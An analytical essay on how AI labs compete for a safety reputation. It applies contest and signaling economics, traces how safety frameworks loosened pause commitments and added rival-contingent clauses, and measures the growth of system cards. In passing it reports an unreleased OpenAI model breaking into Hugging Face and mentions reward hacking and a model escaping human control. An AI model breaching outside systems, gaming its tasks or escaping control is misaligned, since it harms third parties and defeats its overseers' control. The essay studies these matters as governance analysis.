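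Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996) looked for such a race at two large American law firms. Partners had an incentive to promote associates with a taste for hard work, and they used billable hours to identify them. The study found evidence that associates worked too many hours.

A lawyer still gets some work done in the sixtieth hour of the week, and a third month of testing may still find a flaw in a model. Labs could therefore be in a rat race even if their extra tests find something. The tests are excessive only if they cost more than their findings are worth to the lab and the public combined.

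Barlevy and Neal have another explanation for the long hours. In their model, the more tasks new associates take on, the more the firm learns about which of them would make good partners. They point out that lawyers who leave the partnership track after about ten years cut their hours substantially, even though their hourly pay often rises. But lawyers in a rat race would also cut their hours once they had no promotion to win, so the pattern fits both theories. The difference is important for AI labs because in Barlevy and Neal's model, the cost of the signal and the information it carries rise together. Longer testing by outsiders might work the same way.

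Labs can also feel pressure to inflate their results even when nobody is fooled. Barlevy and Neal summarize a 1999 model by Bengt Holmström in which young workers put in extra effort to look more able, and employers know this and allow for it. Labs could face the same problem when they present their results. If every lab inflates its score by 10 points, experienced readers will subtract 10. They will then read a lab's true score of 70 as a 60, so that lab has to inflate its score too.

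### What five labs would spend

Economists call this kind of competition a contest: rivals spend resources on winning a prize, and don't get the resources back if they lose. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys the standard model, which he traces to Gordon Tullock. Here the prize, V, is whatever customers, recruits and governments give to labs with a good safety reputation. Each lab's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. (The prize could also be divisible, in which case each lab gets that share of it.)

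lab's payoff = V × (its own effort ÷ everyone's effort) − its own effort

A lab keeps adding effort until one more unit brings in exactly one more unit of expected prize. If its own effort is g and its rivals' efforts add up to R, that happens when V × R ÷ (g + R)² equals 1. With n identical labs, R is (n − 1) times g, and the equation simplifies to:

effort per lab = (n − 1)V ÷ n²

| Number of labs | Prize | Each lab spends | All labs spend | Each lab keeps |
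|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 100 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 5 | 400 | 64 | 320 | 16 |

Five labs competing for a prize of 100 spend 80 in total, and each gets an equal share of 20, as it would have if none had spent anything. After subtracting its spending, each lab keeps only 4. Yet a lab that stopped spending by itself would get nothing, and one that halved its spending would keep about 3.

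If all five halved their efforts, each would be better off, keeping 12. But any one of them could then raise its effort to about 25 and keep nearly 19. Frank's *Are Positional Externalities Different?* notes that private deals to end such races are often impractical. Five labs could negotiate more easily than millions of homeowners, but a pact to do less safety work would be embarrassing and might break competition law.

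The last row of the table matters most for the period since 2023. If the AI business grows and a good safety reputation becomes four times as valuable, each lab spends four times as much on signaling, but none becomes more careful and their ranking stays the same.

People in laboratory experiments can come close to spending what the formula predicts, though they don't match it exactly. Edward Millner and Michael Pratt (1989) had pairs of people compete for a prize. The formula predicted that each person would spend 2, and they spent 2.24 on average.

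Corchón's more general formula allows for cheaper effort and less attentive outsiders. If the cost of a unit of effort halves for every lab, labs produce twice as many units and spend the same amount, as in Spence's model. If outsiders respond only weakly to differences in effort, labs make less effort. In one version, where a lab's standing depends on the square root of its effort, five labs spend 8 each instead of 16. Readers who skip the long chapters may therefore reduce how much labs spend on the race.

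Labs in the basic model choose simultaneously, but real labs publish in turn and read one another's work. According to *Contest Architecture with Public Disclosures* (2019), letting later contestants see earlier efforts raises the total effort, because each early mover tries to discourage those who follow. With three labs and a prize of 100, each lab puts in about 22 if they choose simultaneously, for a total of 67. If they move one after another, they put in about 36, 26 and 17, for a total of 79. So the openness that lets labs learn from each other's system cards may also increase the total effort they put into competing.

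### When the effort also makes models safer

The example so far assumes that effort does nothing except help a lab win the prize. Some safety work also lowers the risk from a lab's models, and the case for competition depends on how much of it does. If none of the labs' 80 units of effort lowers risk, all 80 are wasted. If half of the effort does, competing for a reputation has led the labs to do 40 units of work that lowers risk. With the larger prize of 400, they would do 160.

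Labs behave the same way in a race to the top as in a race that only inflates signals, and readers learn equally little from either about which lab is more careful. The two races differ only in their effect on risk.

Anthropic popularized the phrase "race to the top" and has since judged the results mixed. The idea is that a leading lab adopts a safeguard and stays commercially competitive, which shows rivals that they could do the same. Customers and regulators come to expect the safeguard, and other labs adopt it to avoid looking careless. The first lab then has to do something more to stay ahead. Rosenstock similarly suggests that well-meaning companies could use their technical lead to make certain signals the norm, provided the signals remain tied to good behavior.

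Whether competition between labs improves safety depends on what outsiders reward, even if the labs' motives stay the same. If a lab can gain the same standing with less effort by polishing its writing than by improving its security, it will choose the writing. If independent testers start trying to steal the model and publish how far they got, better security becomes the easier way to gain that standing.

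Scientists competing for research money face a related problem. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) compares a contest for funding with a lottery. If the effort of applying benefits nobody else, the lottery is more productive because it spares scientists that effort. If writing an application also advances the science, for instance by making people plan an experiment properly, the contest can be more productive. The paper also found that time spent on fundraising did not seem to reduce research effort, which fits the idea that some of the work of applying is useful in itself.

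It warns, though, that applications can take time from other scientific work. Labs have the same problem. If 30 of the 80 units in the example come from staff who would otherwise have spent all their time on safeguards, the 40 units of safety work produce a net gain of only 10. If the visible effort lowers no risk at all, the public is 30 units worse off than if the labs had never competed.

Competition could also enlarge the prize, as might happen if safer models led businesses to buy more AI. In Corchón's general model, the prize can grow with the contestants' combined effort. If each unit of effort adds half a unit to the prize, five labs competing for an initial prize of 100 spend 32 each, twice as much as when the prize is fixed. Each lab's profit is still 4, but the public gets twice as much of any safety work that the effort includes.

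Competition does less to motivate labs that don't care about their safety reputation. If one lab values that reputation at 100 and another values it at 25, the first spends 16 and the second 4, whereas each would spend 25 if both valued it at 100. The lab that cares more also spends less because it faces so little competition. Since one careless lab could cause a catastrophe, a race that improves most labs may leave much of the danger in place.

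### Work that nobody outside can see

In "Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why paying people for the work an employer can measure may lead them to neglect the rest. They considered a worker whose tasks compete for the same time. If a school pays teachers for test scores, they will spend more time preparing students for tests and less on encouraging curiosity or teaching clear writing. If the unmeasured work matters enough, an employer may do better to pay a flat salary.

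Suppose a safety team has 100 hours a week to divide between tests that will appear in a system card and work no outsider sees, such as checking who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If the protection from each kind of work equals the square root of the hours spent on it, so that the first few hours help most, an even split gives about 14.1 units of protection.

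Now a rival publishes an impressive set of tests. The lab responds by adding 20 hours of testing a week and moving another 40 hours from hidden work to tests, which leaves 110 hours for tests and 10 for everything else. Protection falls to about 13.7. The lab is working harder, and all of its hours go to real safety work, but its models are slightly less safe than before.

In Frank's example, people's spending favors houses over vacations because they compare houses more keenly than they compare vacations. If outsiders could compare labs' internal security as easily as their system cards, competition would give labs little reason to neglect one for the other.

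The prediction may not hold. In experiments, people paid for quantity have sometimes improved quality too, apparently because they didn't know how closely their employer could check it. A lab that expects leaks or unannounced audits has a similar reason to do its unpublished work well. Some visible work also supports unpublished work. For example, when a test finds a way around a classifier, engineers can fix the flaw.

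### What labs stand to win

All this assumes a prize that goes to labs according to their relative standing on safety, and there is surprisingly little evidence of one.

Investors provide the most direct example. Nolan reported that Anthropic's newly listed shares rose on the news of its training delay, but that is one company on one occasion. An earlier episode at OpenAI shows how fast a lab could lose its staff and computing power after a decision its backers opposed. When the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow, and he was back within days. The board hadn't given safety as its reason, so the episode is poor evidence that investors dislike caution.

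Customers reward safety that affects them, such as protection against prompt injection, so labs have good reason to fix such vulnerabilities quickly. But most victims of a biological attack would not be customers of the lab whose model helped the attacker. Customers might still prefer a lab with a reputation for being careful, but they have little reason to pay much more for protection that mainly benefits strangers.

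Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic published its own. There is little sign that the wait hurt Meta's business. But Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it had less to lose than a lab that sells its models to banks and hospitals.

Recruits may care more. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. He joined Anthropic the same month. A lab can't easily replace people like him. But other researchers move for higher pay or more computing power, and six months before Leike resigned, most of OpenAI's staff had been ready to follow Altman to Microsoft.

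Governments mostly reward labs for meeting a minimum. California's law on safety frameworks, for example, offers no extra reward for the best framework. A lab can meet a fixed requirement and stop, so the requirement doesn't create a contest, though it may still raise spending at labs that would otherwise do less.

The size of the prize also limits what competition can achieve, because no lab would knowingly spend more to win a prize than it is worth. If delaying a model for six weeks costs more than a reputation for care is worth, competition for that reputation can't produce the delay, though it may lead labs to write much longer safety documents. The rewards for having the most capable model are probably much larger, and Rosenstock warns that expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success. On the present evidence, the prize seems large enough to influence what labs write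 and which tests they run, but it is much less clear that it is large enough to make a lab give up a major release.

### What each explanation predicts

Longer safety documents are consistent with both inflation and productive competition, so the best evidence is whether labs respond to a rival's progress by copying the new chapter in its document or by adopting its safeguard.

Timing can help show whether labs add safety material because of competition or because their models have become more complicated. If complexity is the cause, labs should add material when their models gain new abilities, whatever their rivals publish. If competition is the cause, a new type of test should spread from one lab to the others even when nobody's models have changed much. If there is no race, labs should respond to their own needs and to the law, and large differences between them could last for years.

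Different documents may also follow different patterns. System cards could inflate while promises in safety frameworks become cheap talk, because a lab that wants to look careful may find it easier to publish another test than to accept another restriction. In the table, "information" means what a reader learns about how careful a lab is. The inflation row describes wasteful inflation, where the extra spending doesn't reduce risk.

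| Hypothesis | Cost | Information | Conduct | Differences between labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Rises, even without new abilities to test | Stays flat or falls | Extra spending changes little beyond the documents | Labs copy each other's additions and keep the same ranking |
| Productive competition | Rises, with much of the money going into safeguards | Rises if outsiders can check the safeguards, otherwise may stay flat | Labs adopt rivals' safeguards and accept some lost business | Gaps narrow as others catch up, then reopen when a leader improves |
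| Erosion into cheap talk | Falls, especially the cost of breaking a promise | Falls | Labs loosen promises that would restrict them | Promises become alike and vague |
| Growth of the subject matter | Rises as models gain abilities | Rises about the models, but not necessarily about the labs' care | Labs add safeguards for new dangers | Labs with similar models publish similar material |
| No race at all | Follows legal duties and each lab's own needs | Shows no steady trend | Labs don't respond to rivals' safety work | Large differences can last |

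## How safety frameworks spread and how their promises loosened

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, no other lab had a safety framework. Governments took up the idea within weeks. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a guide for the summit at Bletchley Park that autumn, advised labs to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards weren't in place. OpenAI (2023) introduced the beta version of its Preparedness Framework that December as "a living document," and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024.

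Later that month, sixteen companies signed a text at the AI Seoul Summit that went further than a promise to publish frameworks. As the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) summarizes it, a company should commit not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards can keep the risk below the company's own thresholds.

The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks, and several published close to the deadline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) dates the second version of Google DeepMind's framework to February 4 and Amazon's first framework to February 10, the day the summit opened. Meta and Microsoft also published their first frameworks that month, and OpenAI (2025) released a progress report on its promises from earlier summits. These labs' models are unlikely to have all gained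 dangerous new abilities in the same few weeks, so the deadline is the best explanation for the timing.

By October 2025, Williams and colleagues had counted thirteen organizations with a framework, including the chipmaker Nvidia, the Korean internet company Naver and Shanghai AI Lab.

### What a framework's existence shows

The research nonprofit METR compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed nine elements that they tend to share. These include capability thresholds, conditions for halting development, tests that don't underestimate what a model can do, a testing schedule, some form of oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. METR adds that each policy takes its own approach, so two labs can make very different promises under the same heading.

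The Future of Life Institute graded nine AI companies in July 2026. Five had a safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had signed a separate set of Chinese commitments. Having a framework still distinguishes the American companies in this group from the Chinese and European ones, but readers can't use it to judge which of the American companies is more careful, because all five have one.

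Even across all nine companies, having a framework does not reliably indicate a higher overall score. xAI had one and scored 0.65 on a scale that runs to 4.3, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which had none, scored 0.88 and 0.87.

### Thresholds and the people who apply them

Labs use similar words for very different amounts of harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's figures are more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic uses more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in the framework it keeps for legal purposes, but its Responsible Scaling Policy reserves the word "catastrophic" for extremes such as threats to human existence. Google DeepMind gives no figures.

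Most capability thresholds describe what a model could do, with no test score attached. The Future of Life Institute recommends replacing them with measurable ones, but a measurable threshold constrains a lab no more than a vague one if crossing it has no set consequence. xAI, for example, has numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but doesn't link them to particular safeguards.

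Someone also has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

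The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement. They found that Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases and that xAI's names no decision-maker. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and its board must approve some risk reports. None of the five companies gives anyone outside the company authority over threshold decisions.

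The table shows how four labs have changed important rules.

| Lab | Earlier rule | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training or delay release if safeguards aren't ready | 2026: keep existing protections, but adopt many stronger ones only if other labs do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
| OpenAI | 2023: release no model above "medium" risk | 2025: release highly capable models once safeguards reduce the risk enough, with room to relax if a rival's are weaker |
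| Google DeepMind | 2024: no condition about rivals | 2025: adoption may depend on other labs, a line it dropped seven months later |
| Meta | 2025: a model is "critical" only if an attack couldn't happen without it | 2026: "critical" also covers models whose further development could contribute substantially to an attack |

Two of these changes are easy to misread. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had gone from refusing to release anything above medium risk to considering "high risk" models, and even "critical" ones if a rival had released something similar. But the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, and the new High label describes what a model can do before them, so the two versions are closer than the labels suggest. The provision about rivals, however, was entirely new. Meta's policy looks stricter because it widened its definition of a critical model, but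 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that the company had retreated on pausing.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Provisions about rivals spread quickly. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer bringing on a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it broadened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind added a condition about other labs in February 2025, and OpenAI added one in April. Williams and colleagues found some version of these provisions at six labs. The versions at Microsoft and Amazon are fairly mild, since those companies measure how much help a model gives beyond existing tools, which might include rivals' models.

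The labs reason that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally dangerous model is available without them. Under its own conditions, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that its own change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce that change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Before relaxing its safeguards, a lab would have to confirm that a rival's model had crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards were weaker, and that relaxing its own would leave the total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues doubt that a lab could confirm any of this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it couldn't say for certain whether its own model had crossed a threshold. It would know much less about a rival's model, and many safeguards are invisible from outside.

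A lab that relaxes its safeguards can also raise the total risk even if it remains stricter than its rival. Suppose 100 people each ask one model for help with a weapon. Ninety use a well-known lab's model, which blocks 95% of their requests, and ten use an obscure rival's model, which blocks half. Nine or ten people get help. If the well-known lab relaxes its safeguards until they block only 60%, still more than the rival's, 41 people get help. The labs' reasoning works only if attackers know about the weaker model and can easily switch to it. If all 100 used the rival's model from the start, 50 would get help whatever the well-known lab did.

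The reasoning is even weaker for other dangers. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model roughly doubles the chance that at least one will escape. Williams and colleagues compare the labs to an airline that asks a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers.

They describe two ways standards could fall. One lab might suddenly relax its standards, which all the others could treat as permission to follow, or each lab might make a series of small reductions that look harmless one at a time. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than its rival should slow the first, but a lab could keep that promise and still be only slightly stricter than the least careful company in the industry.

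Labs sometimes withdraw such provisions. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the line that made its adoption of the framework depend on others. It kept a narrower provision that lets it lower the security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker protection.

### What Anthropic dropped and added in version 3.0

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0. GovAI, a London research nonprofit, thinks it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet its remaining commitments.

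Anthropic removed several other provisions too. It used to specify safeguards for two levels of ability beyond its current models, and now does so for only one. It turned its provision on protecting its models against theft by foreign governments into a recommendation for the whole industry. It also dropped a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, along with a promise to explain how it had made such a model acceptably safe. The new threshold applies to models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

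Anthropic removed references to nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and cyber operations from the policy without explanation. Cyber operations had never been a formal category in the policy, and Anthropic covers them in its legal framework. The omission still looks odd, because two months later the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview over the danger of hacking.

Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had in place, and it added four things:

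- Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, including some that only its own staff can use, and explain why it decided to proceed.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals such as automating attacks on its own safeguards until they find more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program.
- External review of some Risk Reports by experts who can see most or all of the unpublished text.
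- A promise to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they work better than its own and cost about the same.

The first two would give readers more information, but Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress toward them. It says the Roadmap goals are not hard commitments. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields and Anthropic has also cut a significant amount from the public report. GovAI calls this a very high bar. Anthropic was already running trial reviews when it published the policy.

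Anthropic's promise to match rivals commits it to adopt stronger safeguards when other labs do, whereas the usual provision about rivals lets a lab weaken its own. But the promise depends on the same hard comparisons between labs, and its "comparable cost" condition excludes the expensive safeguards that labs are least likely to adopt by themselves.

In explaining the new version, Anthropic acknowledged that its race to the top had fallen short in some ways. It had hoped that other labs would copy its framework, and also that reaching a threshold would persuade companies and governments to act, but the latter mostly didn't happen. Anthropic said its models came close to thresholds without clearly passing them, partly because biology tests gave ambiguous results, and that the American government moved slowly.

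Cost was the other problem. Anthropic had introduced its current safeguards alone at a reasonable cost, but doubted it could do the same for the next levels. It cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, judged that protection against the most capable governments is "currently not possible." Competition for reputation should stop spreading safeguards at roughly this point, since labs will copy only those they can afford.

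Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily. Outsiders might then have taken years to notice the change. Instead, it revised the promise openly, which hurt its reputation somewhat but let readers see what had changed.

### The dispute over the old promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had helped design the original idea of such policies with METR. He does not consider the change regrettable. He thinks the old policy worked well when its target was ambitious but achievable, such as making models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, but worked badly when the target was out of reach, because staff could neither meet it nor plan sensibly around it.

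Karnofsky was especially worried about threshold decisions. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required the company to stop or slow its work, perhaps for years. He says this created enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure and expected it to grow.

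Suppose the probability that a new model has crossed a threshold is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. A lab that declares a crossing whenever the probability exceeds 50% will clear models that have, on average, a 25% chance of having crossed. If declaring a crossing means halting work, the lab may wait until it is 95% sure. The models it clears will then have, on average, a 47.5% chance of having crossed, so readers have much less reason to be reassured when it clears one.

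By this argument, a softer promise can make a lab's statements about its models more believable. But the promise is also weaker evidence about the lab, because a careless lab can promise to publish an assessment and then continue as before just as easily as a careful one can.

Karnofsky also argues that a pause by one company would have achieved little, because other developers would have seen it as an opportunity and politicians would have seen it as a false alarm. He thinks the old policy was never meant to force responsible labs to stop alone, and he accepts that Anthropic is to blame for giving people the impression that it was.

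His critics say it did far more than give an impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz collects statements from people who had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, once scolded a skeptic for missing how clearly the policy set out the conditions for a pause. Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy stated those conditions clearly, and that he never claimed they wouldn't change.

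The complaint is that Anthropic benefited from its promise to stop if it had to, then revised the promise before it had to give anything up. On this view, people decided whether to work for the company, support it or stop criticizing it partly because they believed the promise. Mowshowitz sees a precedent in the company's early years, when many people believed, with encouragement from its staff, that it would not push forward the most advanced AI capabilities, though it later did.

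Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the policy unchanged. Habryka called the old version unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said people should hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz preferred an open reversal to a quiet one. He promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The six-week training delay that Amodei announced in November is the first event that might qualify, though it is short.

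The policy had always allowed for revision, and since 2024 it had contained a broad exception for what rivals did, so a careful reader had reason to doubt it from the start. GovAI's researchers had read it carefully and already thought a pause was unlikely. They disliked version 3.0 at first, then came to see it as better than leaving in place a promise that Anthropic wouldn't honor. But ordinary readers, recruits and officials don't usually study footnotes, and the company's own employees were telling them something simpler. The critics are right on this point, and readers now have reason to discount Anthropic's new commitments too.

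GovAI also worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, but most of their loosening had already happened. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had both added provisions about rivals at least ten months before version 3.0, so Anthropic's 2024 example is a more plausible influence on them than its 2026 one. They may equally have been responding to the same commercial pressure as Anthropic.

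### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The AI Safety Index is the longest-running attempt to help ordinary readers compare labs' safety practices. It has appeared four times since December 2024. For the latest edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies, with a cutoff of June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew, such as risk assessment, governance and safety frameworks. The institute averaged their grades but did not set fixed weights for the indicators.

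| Lab | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |

OpenAI's apparent decline in the last column is mostly due to rounding. Its score was 2.28, and a C+ stands for 2.3. In its text, the institute gives OpenAI a C+ in one place and a C in another. The latest edition also has new indicators for serious incidents and military work, which can lower a company's grade even if its safety framework hasn't changed.

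On frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. These grades differ more than a reader could infer from knowing that all five companies have a framework. The Future of Life Institute's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and some had made those promises depend on what competitors do. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board."

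The institute takes a side in debates about AI risk. It exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and in 2023 it organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its panel consists largely of people who worry about advanced AI. David Krueger initiated a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, Stuart Russell has warned about uncontrollable systems for years, and Sneha Revanur leads a group that campaigns for regulation. A panel of AI executives or of skeptics about catastrophic risk would probably have given higher grades for existential safety, where no company did better than a D+.

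Their views would more easily explain why all the grades are low than why the companies rank in the order they do. Some indicators could affect the order, though. A company earns credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, and neither is much evidence of how it protects its models. The finding on pause commitments is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can check it by comparing successive versions of the policies.

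There is little evidence that labs change their promises in response to the grades. Five of the nine companies cared enough to answer the latest survey's long questionnaire. xAI had answered before but did not this time, and its grade fell. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework in April 2026, but legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe, and those are a stronger reason to rewrite a framework than a grade of D. Most thresholds still lack numbers, though reviewers have complained about this in several editions. Labs can raise their grades somewhat by disclosing more, without accepting any new limit on what they build.

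### Revisions since the summer of 2026

After the index closed, at least one lab, OpenAI, declared that its model had crossed the highest threshold in its policy, despite the pressure that Karnofsky described. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that on August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and that it slowed work on the model. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed the designation, its first at that level, under its existing framework.

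Meanwhile OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the evidence about Astra and a separate incident in which one of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI now requires close monitoring during one stage of training for its most capable models, which takes about 20% more computing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, says that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such training run.

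The rule will become a real restriction if OpenAI puts it into its new framework. Until then, it is a statement of what OpenAI thinks labs should do, which OpenAI can revise without consequence.

The number of documents has also grown. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. OpenAI acknowledges in the document that it overlaps with the first framework. The two may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also has two frameworks, in addition to its Roadmap and its Risk Reports.

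### Erosion more than inflation

Safety frameworks multiplied, and the Future of Life Institute describes the recent ones as fuller. But the promises that would be hardest for a lab to keep became easier to escape. This would be expected if the promises were eroding into cheap talk, so that a lab loses less by breaking them. If the frameworks had only inflated, labs would have put more work into them while keeping their promises as strong as before. Inflation and erosion can happen together when a lab writes more about its safeguards and commits itself to less.

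The new statements about pausing fit the same pattern. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made this conditional on other companies doing the same, in several countries including the United States and China, on terms that everyone could verify. That may be the only kind of pause that would work, but no lab can bring it about alone, so a careless lab could endorse it as easily as a careful one.

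Labs did not weaken every clause. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to match better ones, Google DeepMind withdrew its broadest condition about rivals, and OpenAI acted on its Critical threshold. These rules concern safeguards a lab has already built or delays it expects to be short. Labs mainly weakened their promises to stop for as long as necessary while rivals continue. Those promises would have given outsiders the best evidence of how a lab behaves when safety requires a large sacrifice.

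## How system cards have grown, and what the added pages tell a reader

While labs were loosening their hardest promises, the system cards they publish with each model grew longer. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, had about 120 pages. Its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, had more than 300.

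| Lab | Model | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 60 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | April 2025 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | about 120 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 147 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 245 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 317 |
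| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 193 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 212 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | web page, equal to about 135 |

The Mythos Preview count includes a page of corrections that Anthropic added the next day, and the Fable 5 card had 319 pages before corrections. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card as a web page. Its text, excluding the contents of most tables, is about 248,000 characters long and would fill roughly 135 pages in Anthropic's layout. That length includes appendices on other products, which OpenAI added later in the month.

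### A race or a habit

The shorter system cards don't seem to be catching up with the longest, as they should if labs were competing on length. Google's six-page card was far shorter than the longest, though Google puts much of its material in separate technical reports. OpenAI's cards have roughly doubled in length since GPT-4, but that took three and a half years, during which its models gained many new abilities. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 came out two days before the card for GPT-6 Astra and had over 50% more text.

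Anthropic also cut its card by a third between June and September. The cut doesn't rule out a race, because a lab whose card is much longer than its rivals' can shorten it and still have the longest. But there is little sign that other labs were trying to match Anthropic. Very long cards seem to be mostly Anthropic's habit, though OpenAI's are slowly getting longer.

System cards come out so often that readers have more to get through even when individual cards shrink. The five Anthropic cards in the table from April to September 2026 total 1,199 pages, and Anthropic published others in the same months, including one for Claude Sonnet 5. Even committed readers have started skipping material. Mowshowitz headed part of his June review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, "Another Week Another Giant System Card," and skipped whatever had changed little since the previous cards. He again concentrated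 on what was new when he reviewed the Fable 5.2 card in November.

### What fills a Claude card

The table below compares Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two from the following year. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. For Sonnet 4.5, the alignment row includes short chapters on honesty and on reward hacking (getting credit for a task without properly doing it), which later cards cover under alignment.

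| Subject | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Fable 5, June 2026 | Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 74 | 119 | 49 |
| Tests required by the safety framework | 25 | 42 | 31 |
| Hacking | 14 | 12 | 14 |
| Harmful requests and user wellbeing | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Safety of agents | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| Model welfare | 9 | 34 | 27 |
| Capability benchmarks | 0 | 56 | 40 |
| Summary, contents, introduction, appendices | 9 | 25 | 20 |
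| Total | 147 | 317 | 212 |

The Fable 5 card is 170 pages longer than the Sonnet 4.5 card. Capability benchmarks, which measure how well a model writes code, reads charts or handles legal work, account for 56 of the added pages. Alignment accounts for 45 and model welfare for 25. Model welfare concerns whether a model has experiences or interests that matter morally, and Anthropic says it is "deeply uncertain" about this.

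By September 2026, most of the extra safety material was gone. The first five rows, which cover the ways a model might do harm, add up to 129 pages for Sonnet 4.5 and 125 for Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.1 card is 65 pages longer overall, and capability benchmarks and model welfare account for 58 of those pages. Fable 5.1 is also far more capable than Sonnet 4.5, so one might have expected its card to need more pages on safety.

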